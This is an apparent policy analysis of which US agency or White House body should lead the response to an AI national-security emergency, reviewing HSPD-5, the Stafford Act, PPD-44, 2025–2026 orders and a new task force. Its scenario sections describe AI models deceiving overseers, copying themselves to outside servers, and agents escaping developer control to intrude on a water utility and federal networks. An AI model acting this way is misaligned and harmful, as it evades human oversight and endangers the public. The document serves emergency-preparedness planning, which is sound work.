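# Who should lead the US government's response to an AI national-security emergency

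## What a lead agency does and what counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is a fast-moving event, caused or enabled by an advanced AI system, that threatens national security and requires several federal agencies to respond at once. The United States has established arrangements for responding to hurricanes, oil spills, terrorist attacks and cyber incidents, but no standing plan that names who would lead in an AI emergency. The White House, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce and Energy departments (which both have technical staff) and the intelligence agencies could all claim the role. Other proposals would split the lead by task, as the government already does in cyber incidents, or set up a central crisis room like Britain's.

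A lead agency is the federal body responsible for coordinating the others in a given emergency. It does not have to command those agencies, and it may lack the legal powers the emergency calls for. People who argue about which agency should lead often have a broader role in mind, and they do not all mean the same one.

### Four jobs that share a name

Leading the response can mean bringing departments together and settling their disputes, running operations, providing technical judgement, or holding the legal power to compel others to act.

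Convening is the job closest to the President. Somebody has to call the departments together, get them to agree on what is happening, and resolve their disputes. The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003), President George W. Bush's order reorganizing domestic emergency response, gives a fair idea of how far a convener's authority goes. It made two of his assistants responsible for coordinating policy between departments, but stated that nothing in the directive allowed any assistant to issue orders to a department. A convener on these terms can lead the discussion and take disputes to the President, but cannot settle them alone.

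Running operations means sending teams, moving equipment and keeping one list of who does what. A federal agency can command this work at the scene only if it has one of three kinds of authority, according to the *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security. A statute may give it command, as with the Coast Guard and the Environmental Protection Agency in oil spills. The incident may be on the agency's own land, as when the Forest Service fights a fire in a national forest. Or a local government may hand over the authority, as some did for search and rescue in the Colorado floods of 2013. An incident at a privately owned data centre fits none of these unless a statute covers it.

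Technical judgement would be central to the response to an AI emergency. It attracts little notice in most disasters, because many people know what a flood does. In an AI emergency, someone would have to determine what the model can do, whether copies of it remain elsewhere, and whether switching off a given set of servers would help, and few people outside the developers could do this. In 2024 the government's own testers could access unreleased models only if the companies allowed it, as Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) noted in *AI Emergency Preparedness*.

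An official needs legal authority to make a cloud provider shut down a customer's account or a developer hand over its logs. Authority over other departments is separate and also scarce. Robert Roller, a planning chief at FEMA, explained in Domestic Preparedness that most departments have narrow emergency powers of their own, and that the limits on those powers prevent one cabinet secretary from directing the work of another.

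Much of the disagreement over who should lead is about which of these jobs matters most. People who want the White House in charge are usually thinking about convening. The argument for Commerce or Energy rests on technical judgement, and the argument for Homeland Security mostly on operations. Two people can disagree about the lead and still agree on who should do each job. A President who named a lead for one job would also settle very little about the other three.

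### The ordinary machinery

HSPD-5 makes the Secretary of Homeland Security the "principal Federal official" for domestic incidents. The secretary must coordinate the government's resources if any of four conditions holds: another department asks for help; state and local authorities are overwhelmed and have asked for help; more than one federal department has become substantially involved; or the President directs it. An AI emergency as defined above would almost automatically meet the third condition, so on paper the secretary already has a claim to coordinate the response.

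The claim is weak. Bush left every department's legal authorities as they were. He kept the Attorney General in charge of terrorism investigations, the Secretary of Defense in command of military forces, and the Secretary of State responsible for the international side. As Roller pointed out, the directive does not authorize the principal federal official to direct other departments. Presidents have also mostly not relied on the default. Roller wrote, nearly twenty years after Bush issued the directive, that since 2009 no Homeland Security secretary had taken overall charge of a major incident outside the department's core work.

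A presidential declaration under the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief statute, triggers much more federal action. In almost all cases, a governor or tribal chief executive must first request one, stating that the event exceeds what the state or tribe can handle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer* on disasters (2020). FEMA assesses the request and the President decides. After a declaration, federal disaster money becomes available, and the President or a FEMA official appoints a federal coordinating officer (Congressional Research Service, 2018 edition of the primer). FEMA can then issue mission assignments, which its policy (2018) describes as directions to another federal agency to complete a specific task, with funding attached. These are the closest the ordinary disaster-response system comes to one part of the government giving orders to another.

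Whether an AI emergency could make all this available depends on two definitions, which the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) traces back to 1974. An "emergency" is any occasion on which the President determines that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or public health, or avert a catastrophe. A "major disaster", which brings more aid, has since 1988 meant a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. An AI system that shut down a city's water could therefore qualify as an emergency, but it would hardly qualify as a major disaster unless it caused a fire, flood or explosion. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, President George H. W. Bush turned down Alaska's request for a declaration, and a local mayor told Congress that he did so because the disaster was man-made.

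The need for a governor's request is less of an obstacle than it looks. Horn and Lindsay record in *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response* that President Trump issued the first nationwide emergency declaration without waiting for the states. He then put FEMA in charge of the federal response, its first known lead role in a public-health incident. FEMA was not the obvious choice for a virus, and a President could make a similar choice about AI.

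Presidential Policy Directive 44 covers incidents without a Stafford declaration. President Obama issued it in November 2016 because agencies' roles in such incidents were unclear. It defines a "lead federal agency" by how an agency gets the role and what it must then do. According to the Congressional Research Service, either the President designates the agency or the agencies involved agree on one of their number. Roller adds that, under the directive's principle, the role should go to the agency with the most statutory authority over that type of incident. That works well enough for an oil spill, but no statute plainly fits a runaway AI model. Two departments could each make a sincere case for leading, and the President would have to choose between them unless they reached agreement themselves. The directive created no new powers. It was also hard to follow for some years, because the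 White House at first gave it to only a small group of agencies, and many officials who had to apply it had no access to it.

Under FEMA's list of duties, the lead agency appoints a senior official, decides which agencies should take part, sets objectives and priorities, looks for gaps, coordinates the response with states and private bodies, makes sure reporting happens, and speaks publicly for the government. Nearly all of this is bringing the participants together, though it includes some direction of operations. FEMA lists no power to give anyone orders and no requirement that the lead understand the hazard.

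Much of this happens in the Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body in which the agencies responding to an incident set joint priorities while each keeps its own authority. Under FEMA's plan, its members are senior federal, state, tribal and territorial officials, joined at times by local governments or private organisations, and nobody in the group can direct action outside their own chain of command. The group can also be used without a disaster declaration. When large numbers of unaccompanied children crossed the south-west border in 2014, President Obama told the Homeland Security secretary to set one up, and FEMA's administrator, Craig Fugate, ran it. According to the Congressional Research Service, he brought in the Departments of Defense, Justice, State, and Health and Human Services, among others, to support the two agencies with the lead roles in caring for the children, the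 border agency and the health department. Fugate coordinated the response, but legal responsibility stayed with the agencies that already had it. The National Response Framework, the government's general plan for domestic emergencies, follows the same pattern.

### Three scenarios and a finding from 2024

The definition of an AI emergency needs example cases to make clear what it covers. In 2024, Wasil and three co-authors described three hypothetical threats and asked how the federal government would find out about each one and what it could do.

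The first scenario is loss of control. A company uses its newest model to automate its own AI research, and progress speeds up about tenfold. Tests suggest the model is close to being able to deceive its overseers, and the safety team fears it could copy itself to an outside data centre. The team asks for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful competitor might get there first. Within days or months, the company no longer controls the system. The second scenario is theft by a foreign actor. A developer has paused work on a dangerous model when a foreign state, probably with an insider's help, steals its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run the model. The third scenario is the proliferation of biological weapons. A company publishes a model's weights, confident in its safeguards. Within a few months someone finds a cheap way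 around them, and people with modest skills can then get effective help making a pathogen.

Wasil and colleagues called these scenarios illustrative and claimed only that they were plausible. They ran no drills and audited no agencies, so their conclusions rest on their reading of laws and institutions as they stood in 2024. They reached these conclusions by following a warning through three steps.

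The first step is detection. In the loss-of-control and biological scenarios, company staff see the danger first. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report the results of formal safety tests, but engineers who noticed something alarming outside those tests had no duty to tell the government. The second step is escalation, which means passing a warning up to people who can act. The authors thought that a junior official with a worrying report might not know whom to tell, and that a senior official might not see why a model good at AI research was a security matter. The third step is response. The authors found no AI-related risk in the National Preparedness Report, FEMA's account of how ready the country is for its worst hazards. They judged that the government might have only days or weeks to act in an emergency,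 and they asked for a "clearer delegation of agency responsibilities".

They proposed an AI emergency preparedness office that would forecast dangerous capabilities, write plans, coordinate with other agencies and alert the President. In the terms used above, the office would convene and supply technical judgement but could not compel anyone. They left the difficult decisions to the President and senior advisers, and did not say who should get which responsibility.

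The Future Society, a policy organisation that works on AI emergency planning and so has a stake in the subject, notes that California, New York and the European Union have since adopted requirements to report AI incidents. It says a larger gap remains, because "reporting is not response" and no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

The scenarios also show what should not count as an emergency. Job losses and biased software may do great harm, but they build up slowly and don't require several agencies to assemble at short notice. A fraud gang that writes its emails with a chatbot is a police matter. In the second and third scenarios, the stolen or published weights cannot be taken back. Wasil and colleagues concluded that in both cases most of the useful work has to come beforehand, though a lead agency appointed after a theft could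 still trace the thieves, warn allies and prepare hospitals. Of the three scenarios, loss of control is the one in which a quick and well-led response might stop the event itself, and it is also the one least like the events that existing plans cover.

### Why AI fits the machinery badly

Emergency managers describe disaster response as "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported", a saying the Congressional Research Service repeats. That approach is based on the assumption that a town notices the trouble first, but the first people to notice a dangerous AI model would be a few engineers at a private company. Each of the four conditions in HSPD-5 depends on a local or federal official already knowing that something is wrong. The directive gives companies a role in planning, training and exercises, and requires the secretary to share information with them, but it does not require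 companies to share information with the government.

The AI company has the logs, the only people who know how the model behaves, and perhaps the quickest means of cutting the model off. It may also be at fault, and it may have commercial reasons to delay telling anyone. In the loss-of-control scenario, the company's leadership overrules the people who raise the alarm. Wasil and colleagues also describe an unlikely scenario in which an AI company's leaders use their model to seize power, so the government's best source of information might not be on its side. The rules for cyber incidents partly address this problem. Presidential Policy Directive 41, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, allows the coordination group for a serious cyber incident to include members from the private sector.

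A single AI event can be a crime, a cyberattack, an intelligence matter and a domestic disaster, and each category brings in a different lead. If the event looks like terrorism, the Attorney General leads the investigation, acting through the FBI. The Cyber Policy Portal text of the cyber directive names Homeland Security to lead asset response, which means helping the victims of a cyber incident, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to lead intelligence support. The State Department handles relations with foreign governments. The people involved would want different things done with the same computer. An investigator would want its disk left intact as evidence, an intelligence analyst might want it left running to see where its traffic goes, and the owner would want it wiped the same day.

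One of the categories may not apply. Bush's directive commits the government to helping the Attorney General "identify the perpetrators", but a real loss of control over an AI system may have no perpetrator, unless the developer, who would also be the chief witness, counts as one.

According to FEMA's 2023 plan, federal authorities may be "overlapping, complicated, and/or uncertain" in "novel, complex, or large-scale incidents". The plan's remedy is for the President to designate a single lead agency, while every other agency continues to use its own powers in coordination with it. In an AI emergency, the lead agency would convene the others. Whether it would understand the AI model involved, or could make anyone switch it off, would depend on which agency the President picked.

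### An invented case

The following case is invented so that the rival answers can be tested on the same facts.

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, has an unreleased model. On a Saturday morning its security staff discover that agents built on this model are running on cloud accounts the company does not control. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on computers without a person approving each step.) The servers are in the United States and one other country. The agents have used them to enter the computer systems of a water utility in one state and a network of a civilian federal department. The water is still safe to drink. Nobody at the company knows whether the agents got out by themselves, whether an outsider stole the model and is now running it, or whether a colleague helped. Depending on the answer, this is the first or the second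 of the 2024 scenarios.

By noon, several agencies have a stake. The EPA is responsible for protecting drinking water, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, is responsible for protecting federal civilian networks. The FBI would want to know whether there has been a crime, the intelligence agencies would want to know whether a foreign state is behind it, and someone has to talk to the government of the country where the other servers are. Because more than one department is substantially involved, the Secretary of Homeland Security could step in under HSPD-5. There is no Stafford Act declaration, since nobody is ill, no pipe has burst, and the governor has not asked for help.

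Meanwhile, the four jobs still need to be done. Somebody must get these agencies onto one call and decide, when they disagree, whether to cut the agents off now or watch them for a few hours. The utility needs people on site who understand pumps and valves. Only the developer's engineers can say whether closing the known accounts would stop the agents or just prompt them to move. Two American cloud companies want a legal order before they touch a customer's servers, and the foreign one is not answering its phone. It is the weekend, and the developer's staff have the number of one official in Washington, who works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models.

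## Who holds which role in Washington at the end of 2026

Until recently, the developer's staff in that case would have had good reason to call the Commerce Department first. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that made Commerce's AI Safety Institute the "primary United States Government point of contact" for companies that volunteered their models for testing. If the institute or another agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute was to tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the danger.

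Biden gave most of the classified testing to other agencies. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the nuclear-weapons laboratories, was to develop quick tests of whether a model increases nuclear and radiological risks. The National Security Agency (NSA), the defence department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, was to do the same for offensive hacking. Energy and Homeland Security shared the work on chemical and biological risks with the institute. These roles cover technical judgement and communication with the companies. Biden named nobody in the memorandum to convene the departments or run operations once a model had caused an emergency.

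The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. A month later it published *America's AI Action Plan*, which briefly proposes adding AI to the federal government's "existing incident response doctrine" rather than writing a separate plan. CAISI and its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would work with industry so that incident-response teams had standards and equipment suited to AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would revise its cyberattack playbooks to require agencies' security chiefs to consult their AI chiefs and CAISI. The defence department, Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would encourage information sharing about AI vulnerabilities.

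These were recommendations, and they mostly concern an agency whose own systems have failed or come under attack. In the invented case, they would help the federal department whose network the agents have entered. They would do much less to help find out where else the model was running, and they don't rank any agency above the others.

### Mythos and the June documents

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws alarmed officials and bankers. The department that reacted most visibly had played almost no part in AI policy before. As Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* recounts, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement and described the model's capabilities as a "step function change". Bessent and Vice President JD Vance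 had already questioned the chief executives of major AI and technology companies about the security of their models. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took part in meetings with Anthropic and reportedly pushed for a voluntary approach. (Horizon runs fellowships that place technical staff in federal offices, and wrote its guide in June 2026 for people who might apply.)

No plan had given any of them the job. Treasury has long been responsible for the security of the financial sector, which gave an energetic secretary a starting point. Horizon thought few observers six months earlier would have predicted the department's role. The episode is evidence that when Washington has no lead, the role goes to senior people close to the President, one of whom in this case had an exposed industry to protect. But the test was gentle, because officials were preparing for a model's release and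 had time to hold meetings. They did not have to catch a model that was already loose.

Trump made much of this arrangement formal with an executive order on 2 June. Treasury leads a new "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", where the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators work together to scan software for vulnerabilities, confirm them and decide how to distribute patches. Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly lead development of a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability, which the NSA's director uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Treasury also co-leads a voluntary framework under which developers can share models with the government before release. CISA issues binding instructions to civilian agencies on their cyber defences and helps states and infrastructure operators obtain security tools, though by Horizon's account it had lost about a third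 of its staff in a year.

The order gave Commerce a very small role. NIST has only a right to be consulted on the benchmark and the voluntary framework, even though CAISI already had testing agreements with the frontier developers and a mandate to lead evaluations of capabilities that matter to national security. Horizon reports that this surprised some people, and that Commerce became more central again within weeks, after it used export controls to restrict foreign access to one model.

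The National Security Council (NSC), the President's forum for national-security decisions, has no role in the June order. Reporting suggests that the NSC's cyber staff were not central to drafting it, and that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office with a few dozen staff, wrote much of it. That office is also consulted at nearly every step.

Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which governs how the military and intelligence agencies adopt AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as revoking some of the Biden administration's restrictions and speeding up adoption. The NSC does have an indirect role here, because the National Security Advisor reviews several of the resulting documents before publication. Marco Rubio holds that post and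 is also Secretary of State. The NSA's AI Security Center is to build partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, and work on data centre security. The Director of National Intelligence sets priorities for collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI. The Energy Department's tasks include commissioning high-security computing facilities and an AI "test range". The memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department.

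Two provisions of NSPM-11 could matter a good deal in an emergency, although neither deals with emergencies directly. The first creates an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a pool of vetted outside experts whom the government could call on. If the reserve exists by the time of a crisis, it would relieve the shortage of people who can judge what a model can do.

The second may have the opposite effect. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) quotes a requirement for contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" the AI systems on which national-security agencies rely. In ordinary times this protects the armed forces from a supplier who withdraws a product mid-operation. But if the runaway model in the invented case were also running on military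 networks, the developer's ability to switch it off would be one of the quickest safeguards, and the defence department's contracts would have removed that ability on its own systems. Officials there could still shut the model down themselves if they knew it was necessary.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order and an agreement with technology executives. The order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which explains the names of the bodies founded since then. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, concludes that the order puts no obligations on private parties and has no enforcement provision. The order did give the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition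 of the new term. If Congress adopted a definition, it could change which systems fall under existing laws, and presumably under any later emergency statute that used the same words.

The one-page accord commits its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists them: internal controls that monitor models during training and use, a company team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The accord is voluntary, and on legislation it suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

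The board committee is an improvement for the 2024 loss-of-control scenario, in which a company's leaders overrule a frightened safety team, because the team and the auditor could take their concerns to it. But the warning would still stay inside the company, because none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government that something has gone wrong.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force meant to deal with that gap. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the defence under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group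 reports to the President and Wiles. So two of the four leaders come from intelligence and defence, none from Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy, and the group does not report through the NSC.

Most of Trump's announcement was about keeping the United States ahead in AI. The part relevant to emergencies is the force's review of how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other failures. The force is then to recommend improvements to the government's ability to respond, including under existing powers, as Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports.

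The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that this started a 120-day clock, which would run out around 12 February 2027. The force also agreed to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last topic is the closest to a loss-of-control emergency, and the council is not a detached judge of it, because Horizon lists Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia signed the accord, as a member, and one co-chair is David Sacks, who was the administration's AI czar before Clayton.

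According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael will build the system through which AI companies report incidents, to give the government early warning. He is a defence official, whereas the companies' contact under the 2024 arrangement was at Commerce. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord.

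### What the charter settles about emergencies

The White House has released little detail about the force, and its charter is publicly known only through press accounts. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* gives the fullest account of it. The force is to examine biosecurity threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. It works with the Pentagon, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission on recommendations for improving the government's response to emerging threats. It will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its report is to cover the risks, civil liberties and the effects of excessive regulation. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Condoleezza Rice,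 a former secretary of state, is an outside participant.

In all these accounts the force coordinates policy, reviews and recommends. None of them mentions a provision that names a lead agency for an AI emergency or lets Clayton direct another department during a crisis. A duty to notify is still on the force's list of things to study, so the reporting system Michael is building begins without one. Clayton could still lead a response, because Trump can designate a lead on the day and Clayton's title and access would make him an obvious choice, but nothing known to be in the charter gives him that role.

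Clayton has already acted a little like a lead. After it emerged that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, he said that the government had immediately told the company to help those affected, patch their systems and keep it from happening again. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports these remarks and his view that developers are responsible when their products hack websites. But this was a small incident involving one identifiable company with strong reasons to cooperate, so it doesn't show what he could do if a foreign cloud provider or another cabinet member refused.

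The force's leaders also warned companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". They discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites. Clayton expects governance to grow out of dialogue, modeled on how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. This supervisory approach fits the months before an emergency better than the first few hours of one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has complained that the initiative lacks a durable strategy backed by authority from Congress.

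The Justice Department has its own task force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche created in a memorandum of 13 October and the department announced on 5 November. It replaces an AI task force that the previous attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced in January. Two of Blanche's deputies co-chair it, and its members include the FBI and the National Security Division. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its functions, which include organizing the department's civil and criminal cases that involve AI, keeping investigations by different offices from conflicting, and acting as the department's main contact with Clayton's force.

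Coordinating investigations would be valuable in an AI emergency, when several US attorneys might open cases about the same servers. Prosecutors notify the task force of new investigations and planned charges when it asks them to, but ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* notes that they may skip this step in urgent situations, such as an imminent threat to public safety or a risk of losing evidence. The exception is sensible because agents shouldn't have to wait for a committee's reply, but it means the department would be relying on its older habits of coordination in the first hours.

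The most recent development is a 3 December meeting between members of the force and the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates they set. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and to announce a process for controls that, among other things, keep models from entering digital systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance. The published milestones are about preventing an emergency, and include no emergency contact, joint exercise or agreed procedure for shutting a model down.

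### The case for an intelligence or defence lead

Clayton's appointment and the NSA's role in the June order have given the intelligence and defence agencies more of the preparatory work than anyone else. There is a serious argument for having them lead the emergency response too.

Horizon says the NSA has one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, is responsible for the security of classified and military networks and also commands US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace. The NSA works with CAISI on evaluations and will know the results of the classified benchmark. In the invented case, the evidence of how the model got out may be in foreign communications that only an intelligence agency can read. If a foreign state stole the model, the people who track that state's hackers would already have files on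 them. Cyber Command, unlike a civilian department, at least has the means to act against the servers that are abroad.

A lead from outside the intelligence community would depend on intelligence officers to share what they knew, and the officers might withhold some of it to protect their sources. An intelligence official would get that information more directly. Clayton has a further advantage over the NSA in access to information, because he also leads the force to which the companies are meant to report.

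Much of the argument applies to only one of the two candidates, though. The NSA has the technicians, but it sits inside the defence department, under Hegseth. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies as a group but has no comparable corps of operators. Supporters who mean Clayton but cite the NSA's skills may in effect be arguing for a general or a defence secretary.

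The law also limits what these agencies may do at home. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police powers and any internal-security function, the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the armed forces to enforce domestic law, and the NSA generally needs a court's approval to target someone in the United States for surveillance. Most of the trouble in the invented case is domestic, involving a water utility, a civilian department and two American cloud companies. The usual reply is that an intelligence official could lead by coordinating, while the FBI collects the evidence and CISA helps the utility. This is a fair answer for Clayton, whose job would be to convene the agencies. It is a weaker answer for the NSA, which was chosen for its technical staff, because they would mostly be advising others at an American data centre.

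Secrecy is also a practical difficulty. The engineer who understands the utility's pumps has no security clearance, nor do most state officials or the staff of a foreign cloud company. FEMA's list of a lead agency's duties includes speaking publicly for the government, which is awkward for an agency that prefers not to discuss what it knows or how it knows it. Defenders of the NSA can point to its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already works with defence contractors and other companies, and to Clayton's television appearances on consecutive days in October. But a town water board, unlike those contractors, is not used to working under security rules.

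OpenAI and others in the industry have objected to putting model evaluation inside an intelligence agency. They want it under a civilian body, with a more central role for CAISI. OpenAI has a stake in this because its own models will be tested, but the concern also applies to emergencies, when the developer holds the logs and the government needs it to be frank. A company might share awkward evidence more readily with a standards agency than with an intelligence agency. But one body could evaluate models in ordinary times and another could lead in a crisis, so a reader could accept everything OpenAI says about testing and still want Clayton to lead the emergency response.

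The defence department also has a conflict of interest that gets less attention. Under NSPM-11 it must adopt AI quickly, and it must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct at odds with the memorandum's policies. Mondaq reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A developer in the middle of such a dispute might hesitate to tell the department that it had lost control of a model. The department would also be deciding whether to shut down a system its own forces were using. Commerce has a conflict too, because it promotes American industry, so this weakens the defence department's claim to lead without showing that a civilian lead would be free of conflicts.

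The NSA's advantage depends on the kind of emergency. Horizon says the present line-up exists because frontier models have so far transformed cybersecurity in particular. It cites Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, who expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, though many people are sceptical. If someone used a model to make a pathogen, hospitals and laboratories would matter far more than signals intelligence, and the offices that have handled biological incidents before would take a larger role. The intelligence agencies' claim is therefore strongest in the 2024 scenario of theft by a foreign state, and weakest when a model published by an American company helps an American criminal. Clayton's claim to convene depends less on the type of hazard than the NSA's claim to technical authority does.

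The table shows who holds which role as of early December 2026. "Unassigned" means that the orders, memoranda and reported charter terms described so far give a body no particular role in an AI emergency, though it could still use its ordinary powers.

| Body | Present role in AI security | Role in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal AI policy; report due about February 2027 | Unassigned; it is to recommend improvements to the response |
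| Director of National Intelligence | Chairs the force; sets priorities for intelligence on foreign AI | Intelligence support in a serious cyber incident; overall lead unassigned |
| NSA | Decides which models are "covered"; co-leads the classified benchmark; works with companies on security | Unassigned |
| Defence department, outside the NSA | Adopts AI for the military; Emil Michael is building the incident-reporting system | Command of military forces; who acts on a company's report is unassigned |
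| Treasury | Leads the vulnerability clearinghouse; co-leads the benchmark and the voluntary framework | Unassigned |
| Homeland Security, including CISA | Defends civilian federal networks; co-leads the benchmark | Default coordinator of domestic incidents under the 2003 directive; helps victims of cyber incidents; no role specific to AI |
| Commerce, including CAISI | Holds voluntary testing agreements; consulted under the June order | Unassigned |
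| Energy, including the NNSA | Provides secure computing and an AI test range | Unassigned |
| NSC | No role in the June order; the National Security Advisor reviews documents under NSPM-11 | Unassigned |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted throughout the June order; helps run the accord working group | Unassigned |
| Justice Department, including the FBI | Coordinates AI-related cases through its own task force | Investigates terrorism and cyber intrusions; no role specific to AI |
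| State Department | Helps write a strategy for working with allies on foreign AI threats | Relations with foreign governments |
| No body | Judging, for the whole government, whether a model is out of its developer's control | Unassigned |

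## The case for the White House: the National Security Council or a presidential coordinator

In the hypothetical Saturday emergency, the FBI might want to leave the AI agents running for a few hours to find out who controls them, while CISA wants them off the federal network at once. The two agencies answer to different cabinet members, neither of whom can overrule the other. Only the President has authority over both, which is the first argument for having the White House lead.

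People who make this case expect most of the hard decisions in an AI emergency to be disputes between departments, and a lead department would often be a party to the dispute it had to settle. Under Bush's 2003 directive, it would also have to ask the military, the FBI and the State Department for help and wait for an answer. The President's staff deal with all of them every week. They can also put a question to the President within hours, and because departments know this, senior officials answer White House calls even at night.

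Trump made part of this argument on the first day of his second term, in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). He wrote that threats to the country "often do not fit neatly into the categories" that single departments exist to handle, and that adversaries knowingly exploit this.

The President's staff negotiated an accord with six developers and have a large stake in its success. This undermines the argument, sometimes made by advocates, that the White House has no AI programme or industry of its own to protect, unlike the defence department and Commerce. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Democrats have already accused the administration of deferring too much to technology companies over a series of autumn outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies. The outages came from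 patches for software flaws that AI had found.

### From a committee to the President

The President chairs the NSC proper, a small group of cabinet members. Congress created it in the National Security Act of 1947 to advise the President on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy. People also use "the NSC" to mean the White House staff who serve the Council. The Council has three layers of committees below it, and Trump's memorandum NSPM-1 sets out how they work.

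Policy coordination committees do the daily work. A member of the NSC staff chairs each committee, assistant secretaries from the departments attend, and the committee collects facts and drafts options. Above them, the Deputies Committee brings together the second-ranking officials of State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Energy under the Principal Deputy National Security Advisor, who makes sure options are ready for decision. The deputies can settle some questions themselves.

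Above them is the Principals Committee, where the National Security Advisor chairs a meeting of cabinet members. The committee can set priorities and issue guidance on matters that don't need the President, but only by consensus, meaning every voting member present must back the same option or formally abstain. One formal objection sends the matter to the NSC, where the President decides. A voting member can also insist that an issue needs the President's attention, even if colleagues disagree. So a cabinet member who loses an argument with another department can always take the dispute to the President, and advocates of a White House lead value this guarantee most.

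Trump included no separate procedure for emergencies, and he hardly needed one. The chair of each committee sets its agenda, place and papers, and no rule requires an issue to go through the lower committees first. In the invented case, the duty officers in the White House Situation Room, the NSC staff's round-the-clock watch centre, might hear from CISA at noon. Marco Rubio, the National Security Advisor, could have the principals on a secure call by two. They might agree at once to send people to the water utility, which the agencies concerned can do under their own powers. If the Attorney General voted to go on watching the agents and everyone else voted to cut them off, the question would go to Trump that afternoon.

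As National Security Advisor, Rubio would not have to chair the principals' meetings. He may let another NSC attendee, or a senior official of one of the White House policy councils, convene the principals instead. Clayton regularly attends as a non-voting adviser and would seem to qualify. The President could therefore have him run the response through the existing committees without writing a new directive.

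A National Security Council meeting ends with the President instructing his subordinates to use powers the law already gives them. It doesn't give anyone new power over a cloud company.

An AI emergency would also raise the question of which White House council should handle it. When the subject is homeland security, the NSC meets as the Homeland Security Council, with the Homeland Security Advisor doing the National Security Advisor's job and the Secretary of Homeland Security as an extra member. The two advisers agree in advance which topics belong there. *President Trump Changes National Security Council to Align with New Priorities* (2025), from the law firm Akin Gump, lists this arrangement among the main changes from the Biden system. An attack on an American water utility from servers in two countries would belong to both councils. If the advisers had not discussed such a case beforehand,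 they would first have to decide who runs the meeting.

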